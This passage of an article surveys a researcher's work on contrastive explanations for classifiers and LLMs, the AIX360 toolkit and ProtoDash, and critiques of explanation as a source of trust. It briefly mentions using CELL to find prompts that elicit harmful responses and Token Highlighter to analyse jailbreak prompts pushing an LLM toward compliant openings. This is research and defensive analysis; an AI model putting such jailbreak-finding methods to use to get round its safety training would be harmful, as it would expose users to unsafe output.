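3. It masks part of the prompt and has another language model fill the gap, which produces a slightly different prompt.
4. It sends the new prompt to the LLM and scores the response against the original.
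5. If the score passes a threshold, CELL presents the new prompt and response as the explanation. Otherwise it keeps searching.

The explanation is then that the LLM responded as it did because this small change to the prompt would have made its response worse or made it contradict the first one. The paper offers two search algorithms. The "myopic" one picks the best available change at each step, which takes many calls to the LLM. The other stays within a fixed number of calls, which matters for long prompts. The researchers demonstrated them on open-ended writing, on finding prompts that lead to harmful responses, and on conversations that go wrong. *ICX360* (2025), the paper on a later toolkit for explaining LLMs, includes both algorithms and cites a 2025 version of the CELL paper.

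Such explanations are harder to trust than those for a classifier. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even minor changes to a prompt can significantly change an LLM's output, and that meaningful differences are hard to separate from random ones. An LLM can also respond differently to the same prompt. A contrast from CELL may therefore be partly due to chance unless the user runs both prompts several times.

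### Are pertinent negatives just counterfactuals?

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the model's output, such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argued that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem. They wrote it as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_0+\delta) = y' \neq y_0$$

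where $h$ is the classifier, $y_0$ is the original class and $y'$ is a different one. If $x' = x_0+\delta$ is the changed input, this becomes a search for the nearest $x'$ in another class, which is a counterfactual. The practical benefit is that existing methods for finding counterfactuals also find pertinent negatives. For some simple models, these methods come with mathematical guarantees that CEM lacks.

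The algebra is right, but Artelt and Hammer's version allows any $\delta$, whereas CEM allows only additions. Every pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual, but not the other way around. In the flu example, removing both the cough and the fever would reduce the score to zero and change the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) formally defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features that could change the class if they were free to take any value, so the cough and fever qualify. Removing them isn't a pertinent negative, and it would be useless as an explanation to a doctor, who already knows that a patient with no symptoms wouldn't get a flu diagnosis.

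MACEM's pertinent negatives can't bring a feature closer to its base value, and this restriction can harm a rejected loan applicant. If the applicant's debt is somewhat above the median and cutting it to the median would be enough for approval, MACEM can't suggest this, but an ordinary counterfactual method can.

Pertinent positives are the more distinctive part of CEM, since a counterfactual doesn't show which features are enough to keep a class. But Artelt and Hammer also found a weakness in them. If the model gives the same class to an input with every feature switched off, the smallest pertinent positive is empty. This happens in the flu example, where a patient with no symptoms scores zero and the model predicts pneumonia. For a patient with chills, the search would return nothing, even though the chills are important. Artelt and Hammer suggested giving only the pertinent negative in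 such cases, or forcing the method to keep some features.

The later papers also support their argument. CAT can delete and replace words as well as add them, and neither CAT nor CELL produces a pertinent positive. By then, the work that began with CEM had largely become research on counterfactuals. CEM remains distinctive for pairing the features that are enough for a prediction with those that must stay absent.

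### Recent evidence on what helps people

CEM and its successors look for the smallest change, on the assumption that people will find it the clearest explanation. Recent studies give reasons to doubt this. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had people rate counterfactual explanations from three data sets and compared the ratings with the standard automatic measures. The correlations were generally weak and depended strongly on the data set.

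One likely reason is that a change that looks small in the data can be hard for a person to make. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) notes that applicants may judge this effort differently from the people who design a model. The researchers studied how 41 people chose between explanations in realistic credit applications over two days, and proposed a measure that adapts to the individual user, whereas CEM's penalties are the same for everyone.

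*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 628 people. Contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions. But those explanations addressed mistakes that people were likely to make. CEM contrasts the model's answer with whichever class is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

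## The AI Explainability 360 toolkit and his published views on explanation and safety

IBM Research built the AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) toolkit on the idea that different people need different kinds of explanation, and released it in August 2019. A contrastive explanation may help a rejected loan applicant, for example, but a regulator who wants to know how a model treats everyone needs a different kind. The first paper on the toolkit, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), described eight explanation methods, two measures of explanation quality and a taxonomy for choosing between the methods. A later release added two popular methods from outside IBM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features of the input.

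### Choosing a method

Users of the taxonomy make up to three choices, starting with whether to explain a data set or a model. For a model, they also choose whether to explain one decision or the whole model, and whether to use an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation of an existing one. For example, a bank that must keep its neural network can use CEM to explain one rejection. If it is free to replace the network, it can instead use a method that learns a short list of rules.

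PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, the toolkit's page on the main repository of Python packages, groups the methods in this way. Here is a selection:

| What the user wants | Methods Dhurandhar co-wrote | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a data set | ProtoDash | DIP-VAE, which finds independent features in images |
| A post-hoc explanation of one decision | CEM, CEM-MAF, ProtoDash | LIME, SHAP |
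| A model that gives a reason with each decision | TED | – |
| An interpretable model | CoFrNets | Rule learners such as BRCG and RIPPER |
| A post-hoc explanation of a whole model | ProfWeight | – |

Dhurandhar co-wrote five of the original eight methods, and the toolkit later added CoFrNets. CEM-MAF is the version of CEM for color images. TED learns from examples that people have labeled with both an answer and a reason, so it can return both for a new case. ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to decide which training examples should count more for a simpler model, then retrains that model.

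### ProtoDash

ProtoDash explains data by picking out typical examples and giving each one a weight. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, wanted a small set of examples that resembles the whole data set without repeating itself. Their method looks for weights $w_j \geq 0$ that maximize

$$l(w) = \sum_j w_j\mu_j - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average similarity between candidate $j$ and the data, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between two candidates. The first sum rewards examples that resemble the data, and the second penalizes examples that resemble each other.

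The method adds one example at a time, picking the candidate with the highest value of $\mu_j - \sum_i K_{ji}w_i$, which is the candidate's similarity to the data minus the part that the chosen examples already cover. After each addition, it recalculates all the weights.

Suppose two thirds of a shop's customers are bargain hunters and the rest are big spenders. Ann and Bob are bargain hunters with a similarity of 0.9, and Cho is a big spender who resembles neither. Ann, Bob and Cho have average similarities to all the customers of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.30. ProtoDash picks Ann first, with a weight of 0.6. Bob's value then drops to $0.58 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.04$, while Cho's stays at 0.30, so ProtoDash picks Cho next.

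A more thorough version, ProtoGreedy, works out the best weights for every candidate before choosing one. On retail data, ProtoDash was over three times faster than ProtoGreedy and almost as accurate. The researchers proved that ProtoDash's score is always at least $1-e^{-3c\gamma/4C}$ times the best possible score for the same number of examples. Here $\gamma$ measures how closely the score follows diminishing returns, and $c$ and $C$ are lower and upper limits on its curvature. In the most favorable case ($\gamma = 1$ and $c = C$), the guarantee is 53%, compared with 63% for ProtoGreedy.

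In the retail test, the team wanted to predict what 9,878 customers had spent in the year before they joined a loyalty program. They used ProtoDash to choose about 1.5 million regular customers who resembled the program's members, then trained a model on both groups. The model made smaller errors than models trained on all the data or on examples chosen by competing methods. Because 1.5 million examples are too many for a person to read, this tested ProtoDash as a way to select data rather than explain it. The 100 customers with the highest weights were few enough to examine, and 83 of them joined the program the following year.

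The team also applied ProtoDash to 40 US government health questionnaires to find which best represented the others. The questionnaire on early childhood best represented the one on income. Gurumoorthy and colleagues took this as a sign that early childhood affects income and cited a study of social mobility in support. The ranking only measures how well examples from one questionnaire match the answers to another, so it can't show causation.

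AIX360's online demonstration uses ProtoDash to explain a loan decision. It compares an applicant called Robert with three earlier applicants who defaulted, weighted 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11, and lists their credit records side by side. The reader can judge whether the resemblance is a good reason to refuse him.

### Use and upkeep

Two years after the toolkit's release, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) described how people had used it. Dhurandhar and his co-authors all worked at IBM and had made the toolkit themselves, and most of the clients in their case studies are anonymous.

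One client, a chip manufacturer, wanted a small decision tree that its engineers could read. ProfWeight raised the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The article describes no comparison group, so part of the rise may have had other causes.

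In another case, a company's IT division had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with almost 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because they couldn't see why it made mistakes. Experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of the mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method similar to LIME. The company then built CEM into its cloud management software.

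The toolkit's clearest outside success was first place in a credit-scoring contest run by FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score. Data scientists had to predict each model's output from its explanations, and both their accuracy and their speed counted. IBM's entry was BRCG, an interpretable model that Dhurandhar did not co-write. It had only two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind.

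By September 2021, the toolkit had 26,218 downloads from PyPI, and 261 people had joined its Slack group. Download counts include automatic installations and people who try a package once, so they are a poor measure of regular use.

By then IBM had handed the project to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI software. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, reported that LF AI's technical committee voted in June 2020 to accept it along with IBM's toolkits on fairness and on attacks against models. LF AI (2020) announced in September that all three had joined at its entry level, "incubation". In July 2024 the body, now called LF AI & Data, still listed AIX360 at that level, although the toolkit on attacks had graduated.

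Development seems to have slowed since then. The latest version listed in Trusted-AI's *Releases* is 0.3.0, which was still the version on PyPI in May 2026. It added CoFrNets, methods for time series and a contrastive method that picks a real example from the data instead of constructing one. The code was last changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. CEM, Dhurandhar's best-known method, is among the hardest in the toolkit to install because it, CEM-MAF and ProfWeight still require Python 3.6, which the language's developers stopped supporting in 2021. Most of the other methods run on Python 3.10.

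### Explaining generated text

Most of AIX360's methods explain a class or a number, whereas an LLM produces text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presented MExGen, which scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the response. Dhurandhar is the sixth of eleven authors. In one example, an LLM summarized a news article that mentioned the M54, a British road. The summary called the road a "motorway", and MExGen traced that word to "M54" in the article.

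The method removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. This requires turning text into a number. If the LLM reveals its probabilities, MExGen can use

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original response and $x$ is the altered input. If $S$ drops sharply when a sentence is missing, the LLM needed that sentence to produce the response. Many commercial LLMs return only text, so MExGen can instead compare the new response with the original one using a similarity score such as BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context.

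This takes a lot of computation for long inputs, because every alteration means running the LLM again. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. The C-LIME version uses ten alterations per part, so for an article with 30 sentences of five phrases each, scoring all 150 phrases would take 1,500 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300. If MExGen then splits three of them into phrases, it has 42 parts to score, 27 sentences and 15 phrases, which takes another 420 runs, for a total of 720.

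C-LIME removes up to three parts at a time and fits a linear model to the results. Removing one at a time would be simpler but can miss a fact that appears twice, because the LLM still has the other copy.

In automated tests, the team removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. C-LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing tool, on all five combinations of model and data set. Its lead was large for one small summarizing model (14.7 against 10.7 on one data set and 13.5 against 9.7 on another) but slight elsewhere (for example, 61.2 against 59.4 for question answering).

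The team then surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. The participants significantly preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, another version of MExGen, but showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, or for the finer, multi-level explanations over sentence scores alone. They also thought that explanations based on BERTScore were more faithful to the model than those based on its probabilities, although the probabilities had done better in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues pointed out that the survey measured only how faithful the explanations seemed.

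IBM released MExGen in 2025 as part of the ICX360 toolkit, alongside CELL and a third method, Token Highlighter. Dhurandhar did not co-write the toolkit's paper, *ICX360*. Token Highlighter uses the LLM's gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals. It can be applied to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around an LLM's safety training. It measures how strongly each sentence of the prompt pushes the LLM toward a compliant opening such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since used the toolkit to run MExGen on three LLMs of seven to eight billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

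### The case against explanation as a source of trust

Dhurandhar has rarely set out his views alone. He and Vijay Arya introduced AIX360 in a 35-minute video in September 2019, but his published positions come from papers with many co-authors. These papers show which positions he was willing to sign, but not which parts he wrote. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) contains the most sweeping of these positions. Dhurandhar and Varshney are the only two of its 49 authors from IBM. Saleh Afroogh of the University of Texas at Austin is the first author, and the rest are listed in nearly alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show what each contributed.

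The paper criticizes the use of post-hoc explanations to win or adjust the trust of people who use complex models. It cites studies in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. It also cites evidence that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether those were right or wrong. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system that explained its outputs lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the biased model, but the result doesn't show that they caused the drop in accuracy.

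Some of the paper's examples concern faithfulness. One explanation method highlighted almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog whether it was explaining the label "husky" or "flute". Even an accurate account of the model can mislead people about the world. For example, a loan model might use age only to correct other variables that vary with age. An explanation that marks age as important would be accurate, but many readers would conclude that age itself predicts default.

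The paper also argues that post-hoc methods, which it defines as explaining a black-box model with a second, simpler model, are paradoxical. If the second model matched the first completely, people could understand the first and would need no explanation. If it doesn't match, the gap must be explained with a third model, then a fourth, and so on.

This argument would also count against road maps, which leave out most of the landscape, yet drivers don't need a second map to explain the first. An incomplete explanation can still be useful if people know roughly how far to rely on it, and tests like MExGen's can help measure that. The argument also applies more to some methods than others. LIME builds a second model, but CEM runs altered inputs through the original one, so when it finds that a certain addition would change the class, that is true of the model itself. CEM's explanations are still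 incomplete, and people can still misread them.

Afroogh and colleagues propose four directions for research in place of user-facing explanation. In the main one, "Interactive AI", experts in each field would test and certify AI systems, and users would rely on those experts. They compare such systems to acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. "AI Epistemology" would study when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge. "User-Sensible AI" would adapt systems to particular groups, often through a professional such as a doctor or a child development specialist. "Model-Centered Interpretability" would continue to study how models work, but for developers.

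The paper acknowledges that relying on experts could cause bottlenecks, introduce their biases and give too much power to professional gatekeepers. The drug analogy is also incomplete. Clinical trials show that a drug works for most patients, and certification could similarly show that a loan model is usually right, but a rejected applicant wants to know whether it was right in their case and on what grounds they could appeal.

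### How far this conflicts with AIX360

The paper's argument does not apply to much of the toolkit. The paper excludes interpretable models, including CoFrNets and the winning entry in the FICO contest, and accepts that explanation tools help developers find faults. ProfWeight is a borderline case because it starts from a neural network but gives people a simple model that they can use in its place. The paper and the toolkit agree on the need to suit the explanation to the user.

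Two papers that Dhurandhar co-wrote conflict over trust. When IBM launched AIX360, Aleksandra Mojsilovic, who led its work on responsible AI, said the toolkit was partly meant to increase trust in AI, according to VentureBeat's *IBM Research launches explainable AI toolkit*. Arya and colleagues counted the complaints classifier as a success partly because CEM's explanations made its mistakes look acceptable and helped people trust it. The 2026 paper warns against this, because a plausible reason for a wrong answer can make people accept the answer. The experts' 80% approval rate doesn't resolve this conflict, because nobody tested whether the explanations helped staff tell good classifications from bad ones.

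*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), which Dhurandhar co-wrote, takes a middle position. It argued that researchers often develop explanation methods without saying who will use them or for what, then evaluate them just as vaguely. It proposed ranking the criteria for a good explanation separately for each typical use, and surveyed explanation experts and crowd workers to see how the rankings differ. On this view, a method that fails as a source of trust can still be good for finding faults, which the 2026 paper also accepts. But the 2022 paper aimed to improve how researchers evaluate explanations, whereas the 2026 paper expresses doubt that reform can rescue explanations for end users and compares it to building a house on sand. The evidence on misplaced trust supports testing each use separately more than giving up on all of them.

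### Agents and children

*Beyond Explainable AI* predicts that explanation will become harder still with AI agents, which are LLMs that choose and carry out actions using other software. When several agents work together, the order of their actions isn't fixed in advance, and dangers can arise from the combination even if each model looks safe alone. The paper recommends tamper-resistant records and controls that operate while the agents run. It also recommends that experts certify systems, but doesn't call for a law requiring certification. It takes no position on AI takeover or on pausing AI development.

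*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which Dhurandhar also co-wrote, likewise treats agents, people and their surroundings as one system. It observes that AI researchers use "agency" much more loosely than people who study human behavior. Its definition builds on a 2023 proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects.

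His other recent safety work, with Afroogh, Junfeng Jiao and three others, concerns children. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025) identifies risks when children talk to LLMs and proposes a framework for protecting them. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) presents a child-safety benchmark that takes account of children's stages of development. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark by other researchers, cites both papers and a third by the same six people, which uses simulated children to test LLMs.
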